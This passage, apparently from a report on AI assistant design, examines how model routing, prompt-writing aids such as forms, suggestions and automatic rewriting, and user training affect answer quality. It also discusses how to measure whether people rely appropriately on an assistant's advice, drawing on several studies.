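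There is better evidence that users were impatient. The Decoder, relaying a WIRED report, cites a source familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced daily active users because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. OpenAI told WIRED that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. One unnamed source is weak evidence, but the account fits OpenAI's cuts to thinking time for subscribers and the "Answer now" button it added to let users end long thinking early. A TechRadar reviewer describes getting distracted after ten seconds of waiting and then forgetting the original task.

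Cost is another plausible explanation. Gizmodo calls the change a cost-saving measure and suspects OpenAI of counting on free users not to check which model they have. Moving even a few per cent of requests to a slow model is expensive when hundreds of millions of people pay nothing. OpenAI kept the router for Plus and Pro users, who do pay, which fits this explanation. But those users probably also bring more work that is worth a wait, so impatience would explain the decision just as well.

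Later events don't show whether OpenAI stopped routing free users' questions mainly to save money or because people disliked waiting. Its offer of unlimited free chats suggests that spending less on free users wasn't the main aim, although the chats use GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in its family. OpenAI gave no reason in its note on retiring automatic switching for subscribers. GPT-6 may offer a better test, since it starts answering at once, which removes much of the visible wait. OpenAI told WIRED that it might bring routing back for free users when the technology improves. If it doesn't, even with less visible waiting, cost will look like the more important reason. For now, cost and impatience both seem likely to have played a part.

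A company can see a fall in daily visits within days, but it has no such quick measure of invisible failures. If OpenAI judged the router mainly by visits, as WIRED's source implies, its measure captured the harm from waiting but missed most of the benefit of longer thinking.

The press also described the December change as the loss of a safety feature, because the router had been sending conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models. But according to OpenAI's notes, the company had already begun sending these conversations to an updated GPT-5 Instant instead in October 2025, because it said the model now handled them equally well. A company can keep a narrow router like this for a few dangerous situations even if it stops sorting every question by difficulty.

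### A thousand questions

Suppose a router chooses between a fast model and a slow one for 1,000 user questions, 100 of them hard. Both models get all the easy questions right. On the hard ones, the fast model is right 50% of the time and the slow model 80%. Each answer from the slow model takes an extra minute and costs ten times as much to produce.

Suppose users who choose manually pick the slow model for 10 questions, 8 of them hard. This is close to the use that Altman reported for free users before GPT-5. Suppose a router instead sends 70 questions to the slow model, 60 of them hard. The last option is to use the slow model for every question.

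| Per 1,000 questions | Manual choice | Router | Slow for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard questions that the fast model answers | 92 | 40 | 0 |
| Easy questions with a needless wait | 2 | 10 | 900 |
| Wrong answers | 48 | 32 | 20 |
| Computing cost (one fast answer = 1) | 1,090 | 1,630 | 10,000 |

Compared with manual choice, the router prevents about 16 wrong answers and adds 60 waits. If users' time is worth $20 an hour, those waits cost $20 in total, or about $1.30 for each error prevented. Using the slow model for everything prevents another 12 errors but adds 930 more waits, at a cost of about $26 per error prevented. That is too much for a question about party food but sensible for a tax helper about to file a return, when a mistake could cost $200.

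The team can also adjust the router's threshold for using the slow model. Suppose a more cautious version sends 200 questions to the slow model, including 85 of the hard ones. It prevents 7 or 8 more errors than the first router but adds 130 waits, which comes to roughly $6 per additional error prevented. That is too much to pay for trivia but well worth it for questions about medicines, so the threshold should depend on the subject as well as on how difficult the question looks.

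A company might object to the first router because it raises the computing bill by half, and the company pays that bill while users get the benefit. Users may also not notice the benefit. In the older ChatGPT conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied, users reacted to at least part of the problem in only about a fifth of failures. At that rate, they would have noticed about 3 of the 16 errors that the router prevented, but they will notice nearly all of the 60 extra waits. A router can therefore improve the answers and still make the product feel worse.

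The example treats all users alike, but a real router may serve non-experts less well. A router that judges difficulty by length or technical vocabulary would give the most thought to people who already know how to ask. It would treat an expert user's long description of a rash, with dates and medicines, as a hard question and the nurse's "itchy rash on arm, what cream?" as an easy one, although the nurse's answer can matter just as much. A team can test for this by writing the same 50 problems in both styles and comparing how often each version reaches the slow model.

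### Who picks the strongest model

Some people do change the default. Claude comes in three classes of model: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Opus is the strongest and uses the most tokens. Anthropic found that Opus accounted for 51% of use on paid Claude accounts in one week of February 2026, even though Sonnet was the default.

This is a real counterexample, but the figure measures the share of use, not the share of users. Suppose 30% of subscribers have 60% of the conversations and choose Opus for 80% of them. Even if the other subscribers choose it for fewer than one in twelve of their conversations, the total is still about 51%. The week also coincided with the release of Claude Opus 4.6, which may have tempted people to try it. People who pay for Claude are also more likely than free users to know that the models differ.

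The choice of model varied somewhat with the task. On paid accounts, Opus handled 55% of computing and mathematical tasks and 45% of educational ones. The gap was wider in a finer breakdown by occupation, which may include free accounts. There, Opus handled 34% of software developers' tasks and 12% of tutors' tasks.

Anthropic also compared model choice with what people in the United States earn for doing each task. For every extra $10 in hourly pay, the share of conversations using Opus rose by 1.5 percentage points. At that rate, the share would be only 7.5 points higher for a task from a $70-an-hour job than for one from a $20-an-hour job. Among developers who use Claude through its programming interface, the increase was 2.8 points per $10, or 14 points for the same difference in pay. Developers have more reason to switch models because they pay by the token and can set the model once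 for a whole class of requests.

Anthropic suggests several reasons for the pattern. Programmers may notice that Opus does better, people may use Sonnet for simple tasks to stay within their usage limits, or Sonnet may be good enough for most schoolwork. These would be sensible reasons, but pay is a poor guide to how much accuracy a person needs. A programmer can run the code and see it crash, but a student who asks why a proof fails would have trouble noticing a wrong explanation. Some of the people who would benefit most from the strongest model may therefore be among those who choose it least often.

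These figures give designers a reason to keep a menu for people who use one, but little reassurance about everyone else.

### Rules for a default

An assistant should show how it produced each answer, in words a newcomer understands. "Quick answer" or "Thought for 40 seconds" is more useful than "GPT-5.6 Luna". ChatGPT hasn't always done this. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*, a help page from June 2026, Instant could pass a request to the thinking model, and ChatGPT didn't always show the switch when the reasoning was brief. Users who reached their limit got a smaller model that didn't appear in the menu. If a company changes what a setting does, as OpenAI did with Extended, it should show a notice in the product to the people who chose that setting.

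The label should describe only effort. An answer can still be wrong after forty seconds of thought, and a badge that looks like a seal of approval could discourage users from checking it.

Users also need a way to override the default in one step, either for a single message or permanently. ChatGPT's phone apps have let paying users hold down the send button to pick a model for one message. ChatGPT's retry menu lets people run the same question again with more thinking. Both are good controls for experts, but a user who doesn't suspect a problem has no reason to use either.

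When the stakes are high, the assistant can offer to think for longer, as in "This could change how much tax you owe. Shall I take another minute to check it?" Non-experts can answer this without knowing what a reasoning model is, because they only have to decide whether the result matters enough to them to wait.

Starting the answer while the model is still thinking, as GPT-6 does, could remove much of the conflict between speed and accuracy. The new risk is that someone reads the first paragraph, closes the app and never sees the correction. The assistant should mark an early answer as unfinished and hold back any figure the user might act on, such as a dose, until the thinking is complete.

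Finally, the team should measure the quality of answers as well as return visits. Each month it can run 500 random questions through both the fast and the slow setting, and have subject experts grade both answers without knowing which is which. With the numbers in the example above, the slow setting would get about 15 more of the 500 right. The team could then read the questions that only the slow setting got right, to see what kinds of questions its default gets wrong and whether a router could detect them.

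To compare defaults, the team can randomly assign users to them and track both visits and wrong answers for several months. Suppose the group with a router visits 1% less often but gets 16 fewer wrong answers per 1,000 questions. If the team recorded only visits, it would conclude that the router failed. Someone has to decide whether the reduction in errors is worth the lost visits, using an estimate of how much the errors harm users.

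## Helping people write better requests

Even the strongest model with plenty of thinking time works from what the user typed. A product can help improve that text in ways such as suggesting prompts, providing a form or rewriting the request. Teachers can also show people how to write better requests themselves. Which of these helps depends on what is usually missing from a request.

### What a better request is still worth

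In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested different prompts with the same model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on a very hard kind of task. The model had to prove a claim, such as that two networks have different structures, by exchanging messages with a checking program. To check that claim, the program secretly picks one of the networks and shuffles its labels, and the model has to identify which one it was. A capable model can always do this if the networks differ, but otherwise it can only guess, and over many rounds it will almost certainly guess wrong at least once.

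The researchers tried four versions of the prompt on 40 tasks:

| Prompt | What it added | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Nothing | 9 |
| Student | A general direction for this type of problem | 9 |
| Engineer | Practical advice, such as recording the program's messages and leaving time for the final submission | 14 |
| Expert | How this particular problem was built, and a strategy for solving it | 22 |

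These additions helped because they gave the model information it lacked, not because they were cleverly worded. For the network task, the expert prompt specified which local structure to recover and which calculation to do with it. The benchmark's makers had withheld this kind of information from the model. A skilled prompter who didn't know the mathematics couldn't have written the expert prompt. Most mathematicians couldn't have either, because it described how each problem was made. A real expert would therefore probably score lower than 22.

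The student prompt improved the model's approach, reducing the number of tasks with a wrong core method from 24 to 18. But the number of tasks where the model had roughly the right method and still failed rose from 7 to 13, so the total number of tasks passed did not increase.

Three runs with the baseline prompt averaged 9.3 passes and varied little, so luck probably doesn't explain a gain of five, though one model and 40 tasks are limited evidence. The engineer's advice applies to every task of this kind, so a company can put such advice in its system prompt and users don't need to know it. The company can't do that with the expert's information, which is different for each problem.

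Everyday requests have the same two parts: instructions for how to answer and facts about the situation. For questions about rashes, a company can tell its model in advance to put warning signs first, but only the user knows whether they have a fever. Writing aids should therefore mainly help people supply facts. Shu and colleagues didn't test clever phrasing, so their results don't show that it is useless. But in the 2026 programming comparison, structured prompting techniques helped newer GPT models less than older ones, so these techniques are probably not worth much effort to learn.

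### Suggested prompts

A suggested prompt is a ready-made request that the user can send or edit. In October 2026, OpenAI began testing a version in Codex, its coding tool. After Codex replies, a prediction of the user's next message may appear in the message box. The user can press Tab to accept it, then edit it before sending. The predictions are on by default for Pro subscribers who have access to the test.

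Suggestions help with the capability gap because they show people things they wouldn't have thought to ask for. But people accept bad suggestions almost as readily as good ones. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) gave French pupils aged 13 to 15 a suggested prompt for each of six science problems. Half of the prompts contained the key facts and half left some out. Untrained pupils accepted 79% of the complete prompts and 67% of the incomplete ones, although they were free to write their own. Adults at home may be choosier than pupils in a classroom, but whoever writes a suggestion strongly influences what the request contains.

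When untrained pupils replaced a complete prompt with their own, their answers scored about 4 points lower out of 20 than when they accepted the one they were given. They may have left out facts they didn't know were needed.

One option is to leave blanks in suggested requests, as in "Plan dinners for ___ people who can't eat ___". This shows users what they could ask for and what the assistant needs to know. The assistant shouldn't fill in the blanks with likely values, because people might accept them as they are.

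Suggested follow-ups can also keep a conversation going in the wrong direction. In the study of home energy use, one participant asked many questions about suggestions that didn't fit the data. An assistant that predicted the next message from that conversation would probably have offered more questions like those. It could instead include one follow-up for checking the answer so far, such as "Check these ideas against my actual usage".

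### Forms

A form replaces the blank box with several labelled ones, such as "Who is this for?" and "What is your budget?" Forms suit people who know the relevant facts but don't realise the assistant needs them. Since September 2026, plugins for ChatGPT, which connect it to other services, have been able to include forms that people fill in alongside the conversation.

The closest evidence is about checklists, which cover the same information as a form. *Less Back-and-Forth* (Ghosh, 2026) compared three ways of making four requests to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The first was a short prompt, such as "Plan a vacation in Europe". The second was the same request rewritten to specify a role or rules, the context and the format of the answer. In the third, the model asked one to three clarifying questions before answering.

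| Version | Mean score (0–8) | Mean turns | Mean tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompt | 5.67 | 1.00 | 962 |
| Checklist | 7.50 | 1.00 | 683 |
| Clarifying questions | 6.67 | 1.96 | 937 |

The checklist prompts were longer, but they used fewer tokens in total because the models wrote shorter, more specific answers. Scores rose most for coding, from 4.7 to 7.8, where the short prompt was only "Generate code for user input". They rose least for explaining a research paper's summary, from 6.5 to 7.3. That request already included the text to explain, so less was missing.

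The study probably overstates how much a form would help ordinary users. The people who ran it both filled in the checklist and scored the answers, with one person scoring each model. They knew what they wanted, whereas someone who has never planned a trip may enter an arbitrary budget just to complete the checklist. Ghosh thinks clarifying questions may still help people who don't know which details to include.

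A form can also make a request look complete when it isn't. If a holiday form has no box for mobility problems, someone travelling with a grandparent who can't climb stairs may fill in every box and assume the assistant has all it needs. A final box labelled "Anything else that could change the plan?" helps a little, and more so with two or three examples beside it.

Designers should leave out form fields that require prompting skill. A newcomer won't know what to enter under "Role", and the product can choose a sensible role itself. Forms also take time to fill in, so they best suit tasks where many people need to give the same facts, such as tax returns.

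### Shared prompt libraries

According to Zhang and colleagues, people often feel that they start from scratch with every prompt because they have no template to reuse. A shared library lets them use templates that other people have written. *WORDFLOW* (Wang, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2024) describes a text editor with such a library built in. Each template has a fixed instruction, such as "Improve the flow of the following text", and a slot for the user's own text. Users can search templates by tag, sort them by date or popularity, and attach their favourites to buttons beside the editor.

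The paper has no user study, but one of its two invented examples shows the main weakness of a prompt library. Ember, a manager at an American financial firm, picks a prompt called "Translate English to Japanese" and tries it on "break the ice". The result literally means destroying ice. When Ember adds that the text is for US corporate communications, the result is a phrase that means easing the atmosphere. The template specified the task but couldn't include this fact about Ember's work. Ember recognised the bad translation and knew what to add, but many non-expert users would do neither.

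Sorting by popularity can also mislead people, because WORDFLOW counts how often users have run a prompt, whether or not it worked. Good templates go out of date, so a company that keeps a library for its staff should retest each prompt when the model changes and show the date of the last test. Public libraries need moderators too. Wang and colleagues warn that people could share harmful prompts, such as ones for producing misinformation, and WORDFLOW lets users report such prompts.

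### Buttons, sliders and interactive answers

A button such as "Shorter" or "More formal" sends an instruction that someone else wrote, so the user doesn't have to word it. The button also shows them that the change is possible. In WORDFLOW, the editor then highlights what the model added, replaced or deleted, and the user can accept or reject each change. This makes the changes much easier to check than if the user had to read the whole new version.

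Buttons and sliders can only change things that the designers thought of. A tone slider can make the retirement toast warmer, but it can't supply the fact that Taylor plays golf. These controls can also have side effects. If a "Shorter" button removes the warning signs from an answer about a rash, the answer becomes more dangerous. A team can prevent this by marking sentences that the button must keep.

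On-screen controls help only if people use them, and few people used ChatGPT's model switcher. People are more likely to press a button beside a paragraph that seems too long, because it appears when they have a reason to use it. Studies of expert users won't settle whether people without prompting skill will use such controls. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (2026) compared on-screen controls with ordinary prompting, but its 12 participants used language models every day and rated their own prompting expertise at 5.2 out of 7 on average.

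Some controls come with the answer. In ChatGPT, GPT-6 can add diagrams, side-by-side comparisons and working tools such as calculators and bill splitters to its replies, a feature OpenAI calls Intelligent UI. The model can choose the format on its own, so people can get these tools without already knowing they exist.

Interactive controls could help with underspecified requests, because people often notice they left out a fact when they see a box for it. Suppose someone asks how much of a $1,500 laptop they can deduct. A calculator that assumes 60% use for work shows $900. If the user moves the slider to 40%, the figure changes to $600 without another prompt.

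But a calculator that omits an important input can be worse than a written answer. If this one has no setting for employment status, an employee who can't deduct anything will still get an exact figure, and adjusting the slider may make them feel that they worked it out themselves. For tax or medicine, a company should use calculators that specialists have tested instead of letting the model invent a new one for each question.

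### Automatic rewriting

With automatic rewriting, a language model expands or rephrases the user's request before another model answers it. This is attractive for people without prompting skill because it requires nothing from them. But unless the product supplies more facts about the user, the rewriting model has only those in the original request, so any specific details it adds are guesses.

*Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (Jahani, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on image models from December 2023. Each of the 1,893 participants saw a target picture and had 25 minutes and at least ten attempts to reproduce it by writing prompts. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to DALL-E 2, the newer DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 rewriting their prompts. Participants didn't know which model they had or that their prompts might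 be rewritten. Software scored how similar each image was to the target.

People using DALL-E 3 did better, partly because they wrote different prompts. Their prompts were 24% longer on average, and they built on earlier attempts more often. The researchers ran each group's prompts on both models to separate the effect of the prompts from the effect of the model.

| Prompts written by people using | Model that made the images | Gain in similarity over DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts |
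|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 2 | 0.0020 (not significant) |
| DALL-E 2 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | DALL-E 3 | 0.0164 |
| DALL-E 3 with rewriting | DALL-E 3 with rewriting | 0.0069 |

The better model alone accounted for 0.0084 of the 0.0164 gain, or 51%, and the rest came from people adapting their prompts. This split is a rough estimate, because the p-value for adaptation (0.024) implies that its contribution could range from about 0.001 to 0.015. The total gain was fairly small, at 0.19 standard deviations.

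Having GPT-4 rewrite the prompts removed 58% of the gain, with a 95% confidence interval of 40% to 76%. The researchers inspected the rewritten prompts and found that GPT-4 had often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning. The comparison is imperfect because some rewriting also happened in the group that was meant to have none.

The task was also unusually hard for a rewriter because participants wanted to copy one particular picture, so any invented detail was likely to be wrong. Someone who only wants a nice picture of a harbour might welcome the extra boats. All the models are also old. A current model would probably change the meaning less often, but it would still have no access to a picture that exists only in the user's head.

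Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of why prompting skill should matter less as AI improves. Let θ be the capacity of the model, s the user's skill and x the effort they put into the prompt. The quality of the result is

Q = 1 − e^(−θsx)

If each unit of effort costs k, a user who chooses the best amount of effort gets a quality of 1 − k/(θs). Take k = 0.1 and a new model that raises θ from 0.5 to 0.8. A user with a skill of 0.4 goes from 0.50 to 0.69, and one with a skill of 0.8 goes from 0.75 to 0.84. The gap between them shrinks from 0.25 to 0.16. (The paper adds that a better model makes people put in more effort. By its own formula that isn't always true, since the more skilled user's best effort here falls from 3.5 units to 2.9.)

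The data fit the main prediction. People who did worse at the task gained more from the newer model, and people at every skill level seem to have benefited from adapting their prompts. This looks more hopeful than the finding that chatbot users settle into a way of phrasing requests within a few sessions. One likely reason is that participants had the target picture beside their own attempts and could see what was still wrong. Someone who asks for a toast or a tax answer has no target to compare the result with. Hidden rewriting makes learning harder still, because the rewriter may change ten words when the user changes one.

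### A meal plan for a diabetic parent

Suppose someone types "Plan a week of meals for my dad, he's diabetic". The most important missing fact is which medicines the father takes. Insulin and some diabetes tablets can make his blood sugar dangerously low if he takes his usual dose but eats much less carbohydrate than usual. Other conditions matter too. For example, some people with kidney disease have to limit potassium, and the beans and lentils common in diabetic meal plans contain a lot of it.

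A form could have boxes for the father's medicines, his other conditions, foods he dislikes and who does the cooking. Its main risk is a wrong or vague entry. A user who doesn't know what their father takes may enter "tablets", which doesn't show whether low blood sugar is a danger. If they don't know about a kidney problem, they may leave "Other conditions" blank, and the assistant can't tell whether he has none or the user doesn't know. The form needs an "I don't know" option. If the user picks it, the assistant can keep carbohydrates close to what the father eats now and suggest asking a pharmacist before changing them.

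An assistant might show the user a rewritten request such as "Create a 7-day low-carbohydrate meal plan for a 65-year-old man with type 2 diabetes who wants to lose weight". This looks more professional than the original, but the age, the type of diabetes, the low-carbohydrate diet and the wish to lose weight are all guesses. If each guess has an 80% chance of being right and they are independent, all four are right only 41% of the time. The user will notice the wrong age if their father is 78, but may well accept "low-carbohydrate" because it sounds like something an expert would know.

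An assistant can make its guesses about a user's request easier to spot by separating them from the user's own words, as in "You told me he's diabetic. I've assumed type 2. Which medicines does he take?" When a wrong guess could cause harm, the assistant should leave a blank for the user to fill in, since it is easy to approve a plausible guess without thinking.

A hidden rewrite could contain the same guesses, but the user would see only seven days of recipes. They couldn't tell from a recipe for grilled fish and salad that the assistant assumed the father doesn't take insulin. If the user then asks for cheaper meals, the plan may change while the assumption stays. Rewriting can also lose facts. If the user did mention insulin, the assistant might leave that out while tidying the request, and then plan meals without it.

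Hidden rewriting is reasonable when it can't change what the user asked for, as when it corrects "diabetc" or turns a question into search terms. Even then, the model that writes the answer should also receive the original words. To test a rewriter, a team can have reviewers mark every fact it added, changed or dropped in a few hundred real requests. Reviewers should do this before they see the answers, because a fluent answer can make an invented detail look reasonable.

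### Teaching people to question a chatbot

The French pupils who accepted so many incomplete prompts were the control group in a study of a two-hour workshop. Another 76 pupils attended the workshop two days before the test. They learned how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they predicted whether a prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary. None of the practice tasks resembled the science problems in the test.

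All 116 pupils had 90 minutes for the six problems and could use a chatbot, usually running GPT-4o mini. The problems were on paper so the pupils couldn't paste them into the chat. Nobody told the pupils that some of the suggested prompts were incomplete.

| Measure | No workshop | Workshop | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% | 0.022 |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% | 0.385 |
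| Asked a follow-up question after accepting an incomplete prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% | <0.001 |
| Final score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 | 0.040 |

The clearest change was in the number of follow-up questions, which more than doubled. In the workshop group, pupils who asked more follow-up questions also gave better answers. This matters for ordinary use because people usually write their own first prompt and must then decide whether the assistant's answer is good enough.

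It is less clear whether the workshop taught pupils to recognise an incomplete prompt. Afterwards they rejected both complete and incomplete prompts more often, and the two changes did not differ significantly (p = 0.228). A separate measure of how well pupils told the two kinds apart rose, but not significantly (p = 0.15). They may just have become more willing to change any prompt they were given.

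The comparison between the groups also has weaknesses. The researchers assigned whole classes to groups by timetable and had no earlier measure of the pupils' science ability. Their analysis treats pupils as independent, although classmates share a teacher, so the p-values make the results look more certain than they are. They left out 27 pupils who attended the workshop but missed the test. If those pupils tended to be weaker or less interested, their absence could account for part of the one-point gain in scores.

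The researchers followed the effects for only two days. Nobody knows whether the pupils still asked more questions a month later or did so with their own homework. A 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, cited by Clerc and colleagues, found that a short AI literacy lesson did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations. A workshop can therefore get people to ask more questions without necessarily helping them reject wrong answers.

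Teachers' goals should also depend on whether people want a result or want to learn. *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?* (2026) studied programming students who used a language model and found no significant difference in task performance between groups with different styles of prompting. However, only students who wrote good prompts aimed at understanding the material improved significantly more than average between tests. This is a correlation, and students who were keen to understand might have learned more anyway. Still, counting finished exercises would not reveal this difference in learning.

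A company that wants to teach its users could randomly offer half of them a short lesson, then test both groups on new tasks after two days and again after three months. The tasks should include requests with a missing fact and answers with a planted error. If the lesson's benefit is gone by the third month, the company would do better to build the lesson into the product, for instance by showing users a blank to fill in whenever a request lacks a fact that matters.

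## Measuring whether users trust the assistant when they should

To find out whether a clarifying question, a form or a lesson leads to appropriate reliance, a team has to compare what users do when the assistant is right with what they do when it is wrong.

### Why ratings aren't enough

Ratings are easy to collect but can mislead. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, clarifying questions raised both satisfaction and acceptance of wrong answers. People may also praise an adviser without acting on its advice. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. Participants rated the chatbots as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donations didn't differ between the three groups.

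People may also say they distrust AI but follow its advice. A Gallup survey covered in Fox Business' *Most Americans still trust financial advisors over AI tools* found that 79% of Americans have confidence in financial advisers and under 30% trust AI for financial guidance. But *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025), which reports three experiments with 1,176 people and real payments, found that participants followed investment recommendations from ChatGPT more often than those from a professional. When they could choose an adviser, though, most chose the professional.

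*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations. Stated reliance is therefore somewhat informative, but it accounts for only about 18% of the variation in following, so a team that knew only the ratings would often misjudge who was relying on the assistant.

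### The City St George's investment experiments

*AI Advice-Taking in Financial Decision-Making* (Musso, 2023) reports two experiments at City St George's, University of London, on whether a preference for human advisers protects people from being influenced by AI. In the first, 138 people played an investment game for 32 rounds, and in the second, another 578 played for 26. In each round, participants chose an amount to invest, saw advice from an AI or a human, and then made a final choice. Their payment depended on the results.

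The researchers measured influence with the weight of advice, which is how far people move towards the advice as a share of the distance between it and their first choice:

weight of advice = (final choice − first choice) / (advice − first choice)

If someone plans to invest $100, gets advice to invest $200 and ends up investing $143, the weight given to the advice is 0.43. The average weight in the first experiment was also 0.43, and advice from AI had about as much influence as advice from humans. Yet participants slightly preferred human advisers, averaging 57 on a scale from 0 (strongly prefer AI) to 100 (strongly prefer a human). The second experiment showed the same pattern.

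A mild preference for humans did little to reduce the influence of AI, but people with a strong preference gave more weight to the kind of adviser they preferred. People can also prefer a human adviser without distrusting AI. Their intention to take the advice predicted their behaviour better than their preference did, so a team that can only run a survey should ask what people plan to do with an answer.

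A meta-analysis described in the American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI and What Policymakers Should Know* found a strong preference for human advice when people have to act on it. This finding may be compatible with the results above, because the preference could affect whom people ask but have little effect once the advice is in front of them. For example, someone who would never choose a chatbot as a financial adviser may still be swayed by an AI summary at the top of a search page.

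The weight of advice measures how much advice influences people, whether the advice is good or bad. Whether a weight of 0.43 is too low or too high depends on how often the adviser is right.

### Switching to correct advice and resisting wrong advice

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures in 2023 that separate these cases. People answer a question, see the AI's advice, and then answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the definitions:

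- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of cases in which the user ends up right, out of all cases in which they started wrong and the advice was correct. "Switching rate" is a simpler name for it.
- **Relative self-reliance** is the share of cases in which the user ends up right, out of all cases in which they started right and the advice was wrong. This is a resistance rate.

Suppose a test produces 150 such cases:

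| Starting point | Cases | Ended right | Ended wrong | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User wrong, advice correct | 100 | 80 | 20 | Switching: 80/100 = 0.8 |
| User right, advice wrong | 50 | 15 | 35 | Resistance: 15/50 = 0.3 |

These users had 50 right answers before the advice and 95 afterwards, so a team that measured only accuracy would see an improvement and miss that users gave up 35 of the 50 answers they had right. If the mix were reversed, with 50 cases of correct advice and 100 of wrong advice, the same two rates would reduce the number of right answers from 100 to 70.

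In general, if the assistant is right in a share a of these disagreements, S is the switching rate and R is the resistance rate, the share of right final answers is

aS + (1 − a)R

If the assistant is right in a fraction a of disagreements and the user is right in the rest, the user's accuracy in those cases without advice would be 1 − a. For users who accept correct advice 80% of the time and reject wrong advice 30% of the time, advice improves accuracy when a is above about 47%. When a is above 60%, these users would be more accurate if they always followed the assistant.

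The two rates also show how well people tell correct advice from wrong advice. These users changed their answer 80% of the time when the advice was correct and 70% when it was wrong, a difference of only 10 points. Someone who decided by tossing a coin would change their answer 50% of the time in both cases, a difference of zero.

Both rates leave out cases where the user and the assistant agreed from the start. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) justifies this by noting that agreement doesn't clearly show reliance, since the user might have given the same answer anyway. But if a user wrongly believes that the whole home broadband bill is deductible and the tax helper agrees, the error goes into the return without appearing in either rate. A team should therefore also report overall accuracy.

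Combining the rates into one score can hide poor resistance to wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised an overall score for appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points but did not significantly change how often people overrode wrong advice (37.7% with explanations, 40.0% without). In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people switched to correct advice more often when explanations used examples than when they used features of the case, but they resisted wrong advice less often with examples than with no explanation.

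Researchers haven't settled on a standard way to measure whether users trust an assistant when they should. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes three main approaches and reports limited research on whether they are valid across fields. Publishing the counts behind each rate lets others calculate whichever measure they prefer.

### Do people learn how reliable an assistant is?

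An ideal user would start relying less on an assistant that kept making mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used four experiments to test whether people do this.

Participants first answered 30 questions about subjects such as physics, logic and probability, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those again. The adviser argued for an answer the researchers had assigned it. In the first four conversations, the adviser was always right, right half the time or always wrong, depending on the participant's group. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. In the table, "followed" means the participant ended the fifth conversation with the adviser's answer.

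| Experiment and adviser | Told the correct answers? | Followed after an always-right record | Followed after a half-right record | Followed after an always-wrong record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4.5 (123 students) | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: GPT-4.5 (128 students) | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: AI conversation (106 students) | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3: AI conversation (97 students) | No | 38% | – | 48% |
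| 4: GPT-5 (140 adults) | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4: Human (123 adults) | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

#### The effect of feedback

In Experiment 1, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and they followed the unreliable assistant less than the reliable one. Experiment 2 removed this feedback, and the difference disappeared. Participants in Experiment 2 rated the always-wrong assistant as making errors more often than the always-right one (4.0 compared with 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet followed both about equally. They seem to have had some suspicion that didn't affect their decisions.

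Participants in these experiments had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question, 21–23% on average, so a changed answer isn't surprising. Jones and colleagues calculate that about 40% of participants in Experiment 1 would have switched by chance.

In Experiment 3, a harder test, the researchers randomly assigned people to get feedback or not. The fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the assistant argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, people followed an assistant with a reliable record 67% of the time and one that had always been wrong 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

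Everyone had started with the right answer and the advice was wrong, so the resistance rate is 100 minus each figure. With feedback, it was 33% after a reliable record and 79% after an unreliable one. Without feedback, it was 62% and 52%, respectively. Feedback therefore made people more likely to resist wrong advice from an unreliable assistant, but less likely to resist a reliable assistant's first mistake.

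Participants had good reason to doubt their own confidence and follow the good assistant. By design, each had been confidently wrong about two of the first four questions, and the feedback showed them that the assistant had been right about both. Someone who has used a good assistant for months is in the same position when it gives a rare wrong answer about a medicine, so a long record of correct answers can't replace a check on answers that could do serious harm.

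Even without feedback, people could partly tell good advice from bad. In the first four conversations of Experiment 3, when the assistant disagreed with them, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was correct (a switching rate of 0.81) and 48% of the time if it was wrong (a resistance rate of 0.52). Another group, who saw only a one-line hint stating an answer, adopted 25% of the correct hints and 32% of the wrong ones, so they didn't tell the two apart. A conversation gave people more to judge the answer by, but it also persuaded them of wrong answers more often.

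Jones and colleagues found that reliance on the assistant tended to start high and fall when feedback exposed errors. They had expected people to begin cautiously and trust the assistant more as it proved reliable. In Experiment 1, participants adopted the always-wrong assistant's answer in 56% of disagreements in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth. In Experiment 2, reliance on this assistant showed no clear decline without feedback.

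#### The comparison with human advisers

In Experiment 4, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended up with the adviser's answer 83% of the time when the adviser was GPT-5 and 65% of the time when it was human. Those averages include conversations where the adviser defended the answer the participant already had. When the adviser disagreed with the participant in the first conversation, the figures were 83% and 50%.

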